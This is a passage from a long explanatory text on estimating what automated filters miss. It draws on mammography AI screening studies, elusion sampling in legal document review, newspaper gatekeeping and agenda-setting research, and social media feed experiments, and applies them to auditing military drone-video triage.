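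Nine of the 11 cancers in the discard pile were in tomosynthesis scans, which image the breast in thin slices and made up somewhat less than half of the total. The pile held about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis scans and 0.2 per 1,000 ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to establish an exact ratio, but the same software with the same cut-off may miss five times as many cancers per scan on one kind of image as on another.

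The 11 are also a minimum, because they include only cancers that radiologists could see, and both strategies may have overlooked others. Elías-Cabot and colleagues could not use interval cancers to compare the strategies. If double reading found a cancer in a scan that the software had set aside, doctors treated it, so it could not appear later. Both strategies had missed any interval cancer that did appear.

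### Where the cancers lie in a million scans

The Norwegian records fill part of this gap. Hovda and colleagues ran software called Vara over the million stored scans, ranked them by score and looked up which women had turned out to have cancer. Two radiologists had already read each scan, so nobody's care depended on the ranking. The researchers then asked what would have happened if nobody had read the lowest-scoring half, or the lowest 70, 80 or 90 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

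| Share of scans set aside | Cancers found at screening that fall in it | Interval cancers that fall in it | Scans per screening cancer in the newly added slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 of 5,977 (0.4%) | 18.9% | about 24,000 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 34.5% | about 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 46.3% | about 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 61.6% | about 460 |

Setting aside the first half of the scans misses almost no cancers. After that, each further slice misses more cancers per scan than the one before. Using the last column, a hospital can decide whether a radiologist should read 1,100 scans twice to find one more cancer. In the invented clip example, the unit unknowingly made the equivalent choice at one target in 61 clips.

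The 1.8 percent miss rate counts only cancers that radiologists had found, which tend to be the visible ones. Including interval cancers raises the filter's miss rate at the same threshold to 9.4 percent, or 732 of 7,789 cancers. Of these, 625 were interval cancers in women whose scans two radiologists had also passed, so leaving those scans unread would have changed nothing. The filter's extra harm would be the other 107 cancers, which radiologists had found. Hovda and colleagues estimate that overall sensitivity would fall from 76.7 to 75.3 percent, before counting anything that radiologists might find with the time saved.

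So a filter with mediocre recall can still do little damage if the people it replaces would have missed the same things. But software can also miss signs that are plain to people. For 12 of the 107 cancers, both radiologists had independently given a score of 3 or more, yet the software ranked the scans in the bottom 70 percent.

Many of the low scores among interval cancers were probably not the software's mistake. The low-scoring cancers were more often of an aggressive type called triple negative (18.8 percent, against 7.3 percent of those in the top 3 percent of scores), which Hovda and colleagues take as a sign that they grew fast. Many may have been tiny or absent on the day of the scan, in which case no threshold could have caught them.

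The Spanish and Norwegian results are similar for ordinary mammograms. The Norwegian discard pile, at 70 percent of scans, contains 0.15 screening cancers per 1,000 scans, and the Spanish one contains about 0.2. The Spanish figure for all scans is higher, at 0.55, but the Norwegian study included only ordinary mammograms. The two studies used different programs in different countries, and the Spanish figure for ordinary mammograms is based on two cancers, so the agreement may be partly luck.

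Even among ordinary mammograms, the software's accuracy varied slightly with the make of machine. Hovda and colleagues found that it scored a random scan with cancer higher than a random scan without cancer 92.7 percent of the time on Siemens machines and 89.5 percent on GE machines.

### A second check on scans that readers call normal

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software was an earlier version of Vara, and the company that makes it took part in the study. The software tagged the 57 percent of scans it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologists' list, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it showed nothing at first. If a radiologist judged one of these scans clear, an alert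 appeared with the suspicious place marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider the scan and accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists see the alert only after they have judged the scan, which avoids a problem in the earlier British experiment, where film readers could look at the marks before making up their minds. The alert also takes little time because it appears on few scans. Among 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and doctors found 204 cancers as a result, about one for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, but the researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

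The "normal" tags were wrong far less often. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the software group. The researchers calculate that if nobody had read those scans, the software group would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the control group, instead of 17.6 percent more, and its call-back rate would have been 15 percent lower than the control group's. The alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers, about ten times the 20 that the filter would have missed.

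The software also scored the control group's scans, without showing anyone the result, and tagged 107,164 of them as normal. Radiologists who couldn't see the tags found 25 cancers in those scans, or 23 per 100,000. Among tagged scans where at least one radiologist could see the tag, the rate was 13 per 100,000. If the tags made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide only about one time in twenty. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert.

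That looks like the omission errors in the earlier experiments. But readers in the software group called back slightly more of the women with tagged scans than the control group did (1.2 percent versus 1.1 percent), which would be unexpected if they were passing those scans without a careful look. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because they weren't randomly assigned.

The radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software. Some read the tagged scans quickly in the new program, one after another, then went back to their old program for the rest, which the researchers hadn't expected. This left more of the cancers in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without, and the headline figures of 6.7 and 5.7 come from a statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and it held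 up, but the size of the benefit still depends on it. MASAI's results don't depend on such a correction because it was a randomised trial.

### How much of this an armed force could copy

All these studies rely on follow-up that doesn't depend on the filter. A Swiss cancer registry records a tumour however the software or the radiologist classified the scan, and a woman with a clear result returns for screening two years later. Vara's engineers used the women's next screening to confirm the scans labelled normal in their training data. The unit in the earlier example labelled its unwatched clips "empty" and trained on them without that kind of check.

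No registry records the lorries that a drone filter misses. The closest equivalent to an interval cancer is an attack that follows a clear report. A unit could decide in advance that after every rocket attack it will retrieve the previous 48 hours of stored video of the launch site, including what the filter dropped, and have analysts judge whether the preparations were visible. Subelack's method would suit this review, with the relevant clips hidden among ordinary ones so that hindsight doesn't make everything look suspicious. The review would miss lorries that only passed through, just as counting interval cancers misses slow-growing tumours, and it would work only if the discarded video had been kept.

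Mammograms are also unusually uniform. The Norwegian and German programmes take the same four views of every woman, but results still differed between kinds of scan and makes of machine. Subelack and colleagues could use only 119 of their 242 interval cancer scans, because the software couldn't process images from some older machines. Drone video is far less uniform, as Maven's trouble with snow showed, so a miss rate measured in one valley is a poor guide to the rate in another.

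A threshold like Norway's, which sets aside the lowest-scoring 70 percent of scans, also depends on cancer being about as common from one month to the next. That keeps the bottom 70 percent about equally safe to ignore. In a war, the number of targets can rise tenfold overnight. A rule that sets aside a fixed share of images would then discard lorries it would have shown an analyst the day before, because more lorries scored higher.

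A miss rate that researchers measured in 2022 should still hold in 2026 for the same software and machines, because tumours don't adapt to evade a particular program. Enemies do adapt, and a version of the Norwegian table that covered lorries instead of cancers, with a row for each kind of camouflage, would show them how to hide.

The Spanish design is the easiest part to copy. A unit could run the filter for a limited time while analysts still watched everything. In the clip example, the looser setting discards 97,910 clips. At two minutes each, watching them all would take about 3,300 hours, or a working week for some 80 analysts. They would be looking for 10 targets, and people miss many targets when they are that rare. Assigning two analysts to each clip, as in Córdoba, would double the hours. A large force could spare the analysts to do this once for each major type of sensor, but it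 would have to repeat the work whenever engineers changed the model, and the German software went through ten updates in the 20 months of the study.

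## Sampling the discarded documents in legal review

Law firms can estimate how many relevant documents a filter missed without reading everything it discarded. In the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side must search its own files for relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails and reports, so it filters them. Its opponent has good reason to suspect that the filter dropped the damaging ones. To check, a lawyer usually reads a random sample of the discarded documents.

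### How much the lawyers thought they had found

Grossman and Cormack, two specialists in review software, explain that lawyers long narrowed the files by keyword and presumed that any document without a matching term was irrelevant. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well keyword searching worked for a company defending a large lawsuit. The company used STAIRS, an IBM program, to search just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages.

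Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers rated the results and kept asking for new searches until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, the share they said they needed. For 40 of the requests, the researchers then estimated what the searches had missed. They sent the same lawyers random samples of the documents that the searches had not returned, and the lawyers took them for ordinary results.

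On average the lawyers had found 20 percent of the relevant documents. About 79 percent of the documents they received were useful (the search's precision), and they saw no sign that most of the relevant documents were still in the files.

The searches failed because people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers searched for "accident", but the people who might have been to blame for it tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The keywords therefore worked worst on the documents that might decide the case. The researchers also searched the files for a device called "trap correction" and found it under the names "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

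The 20 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of relevant documents the lawyers found, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents. For most requests, fewer than 2 percent of the documents were relevant, so a sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. Even with the narrower sampling, the study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

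*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) adds that IBM claimed a recall of 80 to 90 percent based on its own studies. It also quotes Salton, a leading researcher on text searching, who objected that the low recall measured for STAIRS was typical of working systems and even rather good. If Salton was right, the problem was keyword searching in general, and lawyers using other programs were overestimating their results too.

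### Technology-assisted review and the elusion test

Technology-assisted review replaces the keyword list with a trained model. Lawyers label a set of documents as relevant or not, the model learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and people read down the ranking until they decide to stop. Lawyers call the discarded, unread documents the null set.

In an elusion test, someone draws a random sample from that pile and reads it. The elusion rate is the share of the pile that did matter, estimated from the sample. If the review found $F$ relevant documents, the pile holds $D$, and $m$ of the $n$ sampled documents turn out to be relevant, then

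$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{F}{F + D\,\frac{m}{n}}.$$

The formula assumes that the people who read the selected documents judged them correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from a professional body for legal document review, gives a hypothetical case in which they didn't. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant, read and reject 750,000, and leave 4 million unread. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which implies 80,000 in the pile and a recall of 76 percent. But samples of the other two groups show that only 90 percent of the accepted documents were relevant, and that 40 percent of the rejected ones were. With those errors included, recall falls to 37 percent. (The article's total differs from the sum of its columns and would give 42 percent.)

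A court order in an American antitrust case over chicken deals with this problem. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, told each side to draw 500 documents from those it had found relevant, 500 from those its reviewers had rejected and 2,000 from those nobody had read. The side then mixes all 3,000 together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case but isn't told which group any document came from. With $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ for the sizes of the three groups, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for the relevant documents in each sample, the estimate is

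$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{N_1\frac{a_1}{500}}{N_1\frac{a_1}{500} + N_2\frac{a_2}{500} + N_3\frac{a_3}{2000}}.$$

The order describes a result of about 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat it as a pass mark, because the content of the missed documents also matters. The opponent receives the figures, a table of all 3,000 decisions and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document the review missed. If the two sides can't agree on whether the search is complete, a court-appointed expert decides.

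Even this order leaves one filter untested. It lets the parties narrow the files by keyword first, and the test then treats the remaining files as the complete set. Any documents lost in the way Blair and Maron described would never enter the sample.

### Language models as reviewers in 2026

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company disclosed that a language model made the final decisions about which documents were relevant, and that people checked samples of its output. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether a model could do this. The plaintiffs did ask for the elusion estimates, but the court refused on 30 June 2026. It held that they first had to show a specific deficiency in what the company had produced, beyond "mere speculation".

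That requirement is hard to meet because the elusion estimate is the most direct evidence of a deficiency. An opponent can sometimes find other evidence, such as a reply to a missing email, but only when the missing document has left a trace elsewhere. In the court's defence, the parties had negotiated disclosure rules, and the company had gone further than those rules required. Two days later, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, another court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant.

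In *James v. Cerebras*, the two sides agreed on a test in advance. Their protocol, which a judge approved on 7 July 2026, covers language models as well as older review software. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), it requires logs of how the prompts changed and a sample of the discarded documents (the null set) at 95 percent confidence. It also caps the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are actually relevant, at 3 percent. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reprints comments from someone who had never before seen an agreed protocol that treated generative AI as its own category of review.

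A cap on elusion doesn't guarantee good recall. Suppose a company discards a million documents, and 3 percent of them, or 30,000, are relevant. Its recall is 77 percent if it produced 100,000 relevant documents and 25 percent if it produced 10,000, but the elusion rate is 3 percent in both cases. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a search passes. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024, the parties disagreed over whether to test by recall or by elusion, according to the law firm Sidley.

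A 3 percent cap would be meaningless in the clip example. The discard pile at setting B has an elusion rate of 0.04 percent, and even a filter that discarded all 100,000 clips, including all 100 targets, would pass with a rate of 0.1 percent.

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, published a complete elusion test of a language-model filter, though in software engineering. They were looking for reports of one kind of fault in 7,509 public records. The models excluded 6,729 records, and people later confirmed 264 faults among the rest. Two people who couldn't see the models' decisions then checked a random 600 of the excluded records and found 4 faults. That implies about 45 faults among all the excluded records and a recall of 85 percent. Because the sample contained so few faults, the number missed could be anywhere from 14 to 111, which puts recall between 70 and 95 percent.

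The researchers had decided beforehand that the filter would pass if at least 95 percent of its exclusions were correct. A sample with up to 21 faults would have passed. But 21 would have implied about 236 missed faults and a recall of only 53 percent, so the test, like a cap on elusion, could have approved a filter that missed nearly half the faults.

### The arithmetic for rare targets

At setting B, 40 targets lie among 99,740 discarded clips. A random sample of 1,500 clips takes 50 hours to watch at two minutes each, and assuming the auditors recognise every target, it has these possible results:

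| Missed targets in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses in the pile | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 66 | 47% |
| 2 or more | 12% | 133 or more | 31% or less |

True recall is 60 percent, but no possible audit result gives an estimate close to that. More often than not, the audit finds no relevant documents, so the estimated recall is 100 percent. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) reports that the elusion test gave "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates" for legal documents, and small counts like these would produce that pattern.

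When a sample of $n$ items contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence, and an honest report would include that margin of error. For 1,500 clips the upper limit is 0.2 percent, or 200 targets in the discard pile, so recall could be as low as 23 percent.

Auditors would need to sample about 7,200 clips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40 targets. (Dividing 3 by the elusion rate gives 7,500, because that shortcut ignores what share of the pile is sampled.) Watching the sample would take 240 hours, while watching the 260 clips the filter selects takes under nine. Finding one target would show only that the filter misses something. Even if auditors watched half the pile, which would take about 1,660 hours, they could say only that recall was probably between 53 and 68 percent.

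Lawyers rarely face numbers this bad, because relevant documents are much more common in their discard piles. In the ACEDS example, the elusion rate was 2 percent, 50 times the rate at setting B.

A unit could spread the audit over a year. If 100,000 clips arrive each day and auditors spend ten hours a day watching 300 of the discarded ones, they will find a missed target about once every eight days. After a year they will have found about 44, enough to place recall between roughly 54 and 68 percent. This estimate holds only if the detector, the terrain and the enemy's habits stay the same all year, which is unlikely in a war. The unit could still use the running total to notice a sudden collapse in recall sooner than it would without an audit.

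### Looking where the misses are likely to be

Auditors can find more misses per hour by taking more of their sample from just below the threshold. In the clip example, the 1,830 clips between the two settings hold 30 of the 40 missed targets. If the auditors watch half of those clips and 1 percent of the other 97,910, they will find about 15 targets in about 1,900 clips. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average.

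The auditors sample the upper band more heavily than the lower region, so they have to weight each target they find by the number of clips it represents. A target from the upper band counts as 2 and one from the lower region as 100. Nine times out of ten the auditors will find nothing in the lower region, and they will estimate recall at about 67 percent. One time in ten they will find a target there, and the estimate will drop to about 32 percent. The sample therefore measures the upper band well, but estimates for the lower region are still mostly guesswork.

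Blair and Maron did something similar with documents that partly matched their searches. If a search required four terms, they sampled documents that contained only one, two or three of them. There are 14 such combinations. Blair argues that if these groups contain few relevant documents, the rest of the collection is unlikely to hold many more. That is reasonable for documents that nearly matched, but a memo about the "air truck" might contain none of the original terms. Similarly, a detector can score a donkey cart as plain background, far below any threshold.

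Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses weighted sampling to check a filter for low-quality posts. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, describe a model that scores the doubtful posts that simpler software can't settle. Reviewers see the posts that score above a threshold, and the rest go through without review, apart from a sample that people audit. The system records the probability $q_i$ that each post had of being reviewed, and the estimate is

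$$\text{miss rate} \approx \frac{\sum_{\text{low-quality, let through}} 1/q_i}{\sum_{\text{all low-quality}} 1/q_i},$$

where both sums cover only posts that a person has judged. The weights work like those for the clips above. By this measure the new model missed about 13 percent of the low-quality posts, slightly fewer than its predecessor, while letting through 42 percent of the doubtful posts instead of 20 percent. Gao and colleagues don't give the share of posts they audit, so outsiders can't judge the margin of error.

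They also used stored data to test retraining the model mainly on mistakes that people had observed. When the lower-scoring half of the posts was let through, the retrained model missed 72 percent of the low-quality ones, which is worse than choosing half at random. A model retrained on a representative sample missed 16 percent. The audit records exist partly to prevent this effect of one-sided feedback.

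### A second filter, or a full review now and then

Analysts can also find misses with little effort by running a second filter over the same raw material and comparing the results. Suppose the second filter passes 50 of the 100 targets, and analysts find that setting B had also passed 30 of those 50. If the two filters miss targets independently, B's recall is about 30/50, or 60 percent. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch carry a mark.

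The estimate will be much too high if both filters miss the same things. Two detectors trained on similar video will probably both miss lorries under camouflage netting. If B also found 45 of the second filter's 50 targets, the estimate would be 90 percent, however many lorries both had missed. A second sensor is therefore a better choice than a second model. People in the unit must also check everything the second filter passes, including its false alarms.

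A full review of the discard pile, as in the Spanish trial, removes sampling error but takes about 3,300 hours a batch, so a unit might do it once or twice a year, or limit it to one day of one camera's output. A short period can be misleading because vehicles travel in convoys, so a single hour of video may contain all the day's misses or none.

Full reviews and samples both rely on people to find something very rare. If the reviewers missed 30 percent of targets, as in the laboratory experiments on rare targets, they would find 28 of the 40, and recall would appear to be 68 percent. Mixing planted targets into the audit would let the unit measure the reviewers' miss rate and correct for it.

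### What a military audit would need

The first requirement is that the discarded material still exists. Storage is affordable for ordinary video, since the 100,000 clips amount to about 3,300 hours, or 7.5 terabytes at 5 megabits a second. Where software filters data aboard a drone or a ship with a slow link, sending everything home may be impossible. The system could instead choose a small random share of the clips before scoring them and keep those whatever their score. To allow a weighted estimate later, it would have to log the model version, the threshold and the probability of selection for each clip, as Pinterest's system does.

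Someone must also judge which of the sampled clips matter. Blair and Maron used the lawyers who had requested the documents, and when they sent the lawyers some sets twice, the judgments were almost perfectly consistent. The military equivalent would be an analyst who knows the operation and isn't limited to the detector's classes, which left out the donkey cart. The analyst should see the discarded clips mixed with ones the filter passed, as the chicken order requires, so that they don't expect every clip to be empty.

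The analyst time an audit requires is the hardest part to justify. Fifty hours of random auditing will find less than one missed target on average, while 61 hours at setting A, the looser setting, would find 30 more targets. A commander short of analysts could reasonably choose the looser setting over the audit, but without some auditing would have no sound basis for knowing what that setting gains or still misses.

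An audit repeated until the result looks good is worthless, because a poor filter will eventually pass by luck. The legal field has had trouble with this too, and Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) wrote that most rules for deciding when to stop such a review lacked valid statistical guarantees. They proposed rules that have them. A unit should fix its sample size and pass mark before anyone watches a clip, and restart the audit after each change to the model.

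Finally, the auditor has to be free to report bad news. Blair describes heavy pressure for a good result in the STAIRS study, since the company relied on the program's reputation in settling lawsuits and IBM was trying to sell it. He warns that a researcher employed by a software vendor could lose their job over a poor result. He also writes that a sloppy evaluator can build an entire career on bad recall estimates. An auditor who finds few of the missed documents will report a high recall, so careless work makes the system look better than it is.

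In a lawsuit, the opposing party has a motive to look for documents the other side overlooked because it gains from each one, and in the chicken case it could see the results for itself. Nobody inside a military programme gains from finding what the filter missed, and the enemy, who benefits from the misses, won't report them. The nearest substitute is probably an audit team that reports to the commander who would suffer from a miss and doesn't depend on the programme office or its contractor for budget or promotions.

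The accounts of Maven, Pathfinder and NORAD's radars described earlier mention no official rule requiring anyone to sample what the software discards, though testing documents they don't cover may contain one. American courts don't require such sampling in every lawsuit either. The parties in the Cerebras case have it because they negotiated it before the review, while the plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case asked for the figures afterwards and were refused. An armed force buying triage software likewise has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it could ask for access to the discarded material, the scores and the logs.

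## Newspaper editors, ranked feeds and the power to choose what is considered

Auditors who sample a discard pile can estimate how many relevant items it holds, but they seldom learn why each item was discarded. In February 1949 the journalism researcher David Manning White collected a full week of discards with the reasons for them, by asking a newspaper editor to keep every story he rejected and write on it why. White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964), which calls the editor Mr Gates, was one of the first studies of gatekeeping, the process of deciding which items reach an audience.

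### Mr Gates and his box of rejected stories

Mr Gates worked for a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 in a Midwestern city. He picked the national and international stories for the front page from the copy that three news agencies sent by wire, and put the rejected stories in a box. At one in the morning, when his pages were finished, he went through the box and wrote down whatever reasons he could remember for rejecting them. This took him one and a half to two hours a night.

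He received about 12,400 column inches that week and used 1,297, roughly a tenth. The last column of this table is calculated from White's measurements for six of the thirteen kinds of story.

| Kind of story | Inches received | Inches used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 205 | 63 | 31% |
| Farming | 301 | 78 | 26% |
| National politics | 1,722 | 205 | 12% |
| International politics | 1,804 | 176 | 10% |
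| Crime | 527 | 41 | 8% |
| Human interest | 4,171 | 301 | 7% |

Mr Gates rejected a larger share of human interest stories than of any other kind, although he told White that he went for them "in a big way". They still took up the most space in his pages because the agencies sent so many, so anyone who looked only at the pages would have believed him.

White's table lists 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories. In 423 cases Mr Gates thought the story wasn't worth reporting at all, with notes such as "not interesting", "propaganda" and "He's too Red". The other 910 were about choosing between reports, and a lack of space was the reason in 640 of those. White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective.

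Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, point out that few of Mr Gates's reasons were blatantly subjective and that most were about space or style. That is fair, but "no space" is less neutral than it sounds, because the editor chose the stories that filled the page. On 9 February all three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, criticised their reporting of a trial in Hungary. Mr Gates rejected the first version as propaganda. On the second he wrote "No space—pure propaganda", and on the third simply "Would pass", meaning that he would leave it out. If he had written only "No space" on the second, the note would not have shown that he objected to the story itself.

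His standard also rose during the evening. A story with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining space at eleven. The analysts in the clip example face the same problem as their hours run out, but their list is sorted, whereas his copy arrived whenever the agencies sent it.

Reasons written afterwards can be wrong even when the writer is honest. White told Reese and Ballinger that, as a copy editor in the summer of 1947, he handled the columns of Westbrook Pegler, a conservative he disliked. When his managing editor noticed that the columns were getting shorter, White replied that he was cutting passages likely to offend readers, and pointed to a remark about the Catholic Church in that day's column. He later accepted that his liberal politics had undoubtedly affected the cuts.

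Reese and Ballinger's larger objection is that White studied the wrong gate. Reporters, bureau chiefs and agency editors had already made their choices before any copy reached Mr Gates, who was mostly choosing between near-identical accounts of the same events. Gieber (1956) studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin newspapers and found that they were passive and did not examine incoming copy in a truly critical way. Whitney (1982) describes a study of 24 Iowa newspapers that relied on a single agency wire. It compared how the wire and the papers ranked 13 kinds of content and found agreement of 0.915, where 1 is perfect. By the time Dimmick reviewed the field in *The Gate Keeper* (1974), researchers had widened their attention from editors' biases to the organisations they worked in.

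The word "gatekeeper" comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied how food reaches a family's table. Food travels through channels, such as the shop, the garden or home canning, and each channel has several steps. To understand what happens when one channel closes, a researcher has to know which others open. Lewin added that either impartial rules or people with the power to decide control each gate, and that the researcher's first job is to find out who those people are.

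NORAD's minimum radar speed was an impartial rule in Lewin's sense, because it applied equally to geese and balloons. But people had chosen the number, so an impartial rule differs from a human gatekeeper in when people make the decision. Mr Gates decided story by story, while whoever set the minimum speed decided once for all slow-flying objects. Lewin's idea of channels also fits the balloon case well, since word of the earlier balloons did get through, but through a different channel, to different people.

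### Agenda-setting and the direction of cause

Gatekeeping research studies how stories are selected for print. Agenda-setting is the effect of that selection on what people think about. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had already written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) tested this idea on the 1968 presidential election.

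McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 randomly chosen voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were all still undecided to some degree. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they collected the nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that supplied nearly all the town's political news, and measured how much attention each issue received. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' ranking of the issues was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For minor items it was 0.979.

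These correlations are unusually high for social science, and one reason may be that they rest on so few data points. The paper's tables list five main issues, including foreign policy and law and order. If the correlation uses those five points, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to almost 1. The data also describe the town as a whole, so they don't show that people who read more about crime worried more about it.

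The harder objection is that editors may print what their readers already care about, or that editors and readers may both be responding to the same events. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but argued against both alternatives. They reasoned that few voters could observe the campaign except through the news, so voters could hardly be responding to it independently. They also thought the editors were unlikely to be following the concerns of Chapel Hill voters, because five of the nine sources were national and none of the others was based in the town.

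McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters attended mainly to news about their own side. For the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, they compared each group's priorities with all the news and with the news about its own candidate or party. The priorities matched all the news better in 18 of 24 comparisons. This result doesn't show who sets the media's agenda, but McCombs and Shaw thought the coverage reflected to a considerable degree what the candidates chose to emphasise.

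McCombs wrote in a review of later research that the vast majority of comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's give correlations of 0.5 or better. One covering the whole of the 1960s gave 0.78. Experiments tested whether the coverage caused the public's priorities. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) edited newscasts before people watched them. Viewers who saw more stories about a weakness in national defence came to rate defence as a more important problem. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field moved on from studying which issues people consider important to studying which features of an issue or candidate they notice.

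A military filter can produce this second kind of effect even when the reader makes no mistake. In the earlier example, setting B passes 52 of the 55 lorries in the open and 8 of the 45 under camouflage netting. Every report the analysts write is accurate. But a commander who reads them all will see that 13 percent of the reported lorries were under netting, when the true figure is 45 percent, and may conclude that this enemy rarely bothers with camouflage. That conclusion could affect where patrols go and which sensors the unit buys.

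### Matters that never come up for decision

Some researchers studied power in American towns by picking important decisions and recording who got their way. Robert Dahl did this in New Haven and found that power was widely spread. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the Bryn Mawr College political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that this method misses a second way people exercise power, which is by upholding values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public life, so that nobody gets to decide them.

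Bachrach and Baratz discuss a citizens' commission that advised the mayor of New Haven. The commission neither proposed policies nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the mayor was skilled at guessing what the commission would accept, so it might equally have been so powerful that he never proposed anything it would oppose. The record of decisions would be the same either way. Analysts have the same difficulty with an empty queue, which may mean that little happened that day or that the algorithm's threshold is strict.

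*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named this idea nondecision-making and defined it as the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. In a small town that two sociologists had studied, the school administrators had serious grievances but did not share the rural values of the town's leaders. They knew this, and they knew that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet and their grievances never came to a vote.

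Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, criticized the theory, observing that nobody, including its inventors, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He thought the concept made unrealistic assumptions about politics and required data that were hard or impossible to get. Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this criticism. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible but maintained that a researcher can observe the unvoiced grievance and the customs that suppress it. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in how a community works.

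Both objections are easier to answer for a filter than for a town. A grievance that nobody voiced in 1960 is lost, but if the armed force stores the clips that scored below the threshold, an auditor can still watch them. The data Wolfinger found missing can then be collected, though doing so takes work. Debnam's distinction between covert control and general bias can also be applied in practice. An officer who raises a threshold to keep an embarrassing kind of target out of the reports is exercising covert control, while a list of object classes that engineers wrote for one war and nobody revised for the next is a general bias. The analysts' screens look alike in both cases, but a log of who changed which setting, and when, would distinguish them.

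General VanHerck's account of the speed gates resembles the second case. He did not describe anyone at NORAD rejecting a proposal to look for balloons, and the intelligence officials who knew about the balloons were outside the part of the organisation where the question would have come up.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

A ranked feed is the list of posts that a social media platform orders for each user. It resembles a military triage algorithm more closely than a newspaper does, because no editor reads the posts that end up at the bottom. It also allows much better experiments than a newspaper does, because researchers can change the ranking for some users at random and leave it alone for the rest.

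The largest set of feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Academic researchers designed it with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published the first results in July 2023. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

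In a second experiment, *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of the eight attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance shifted measurably. In a third, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The participants saw far less political news and ended up knowing less about the news, but their political attitudes again showed no measurable change.

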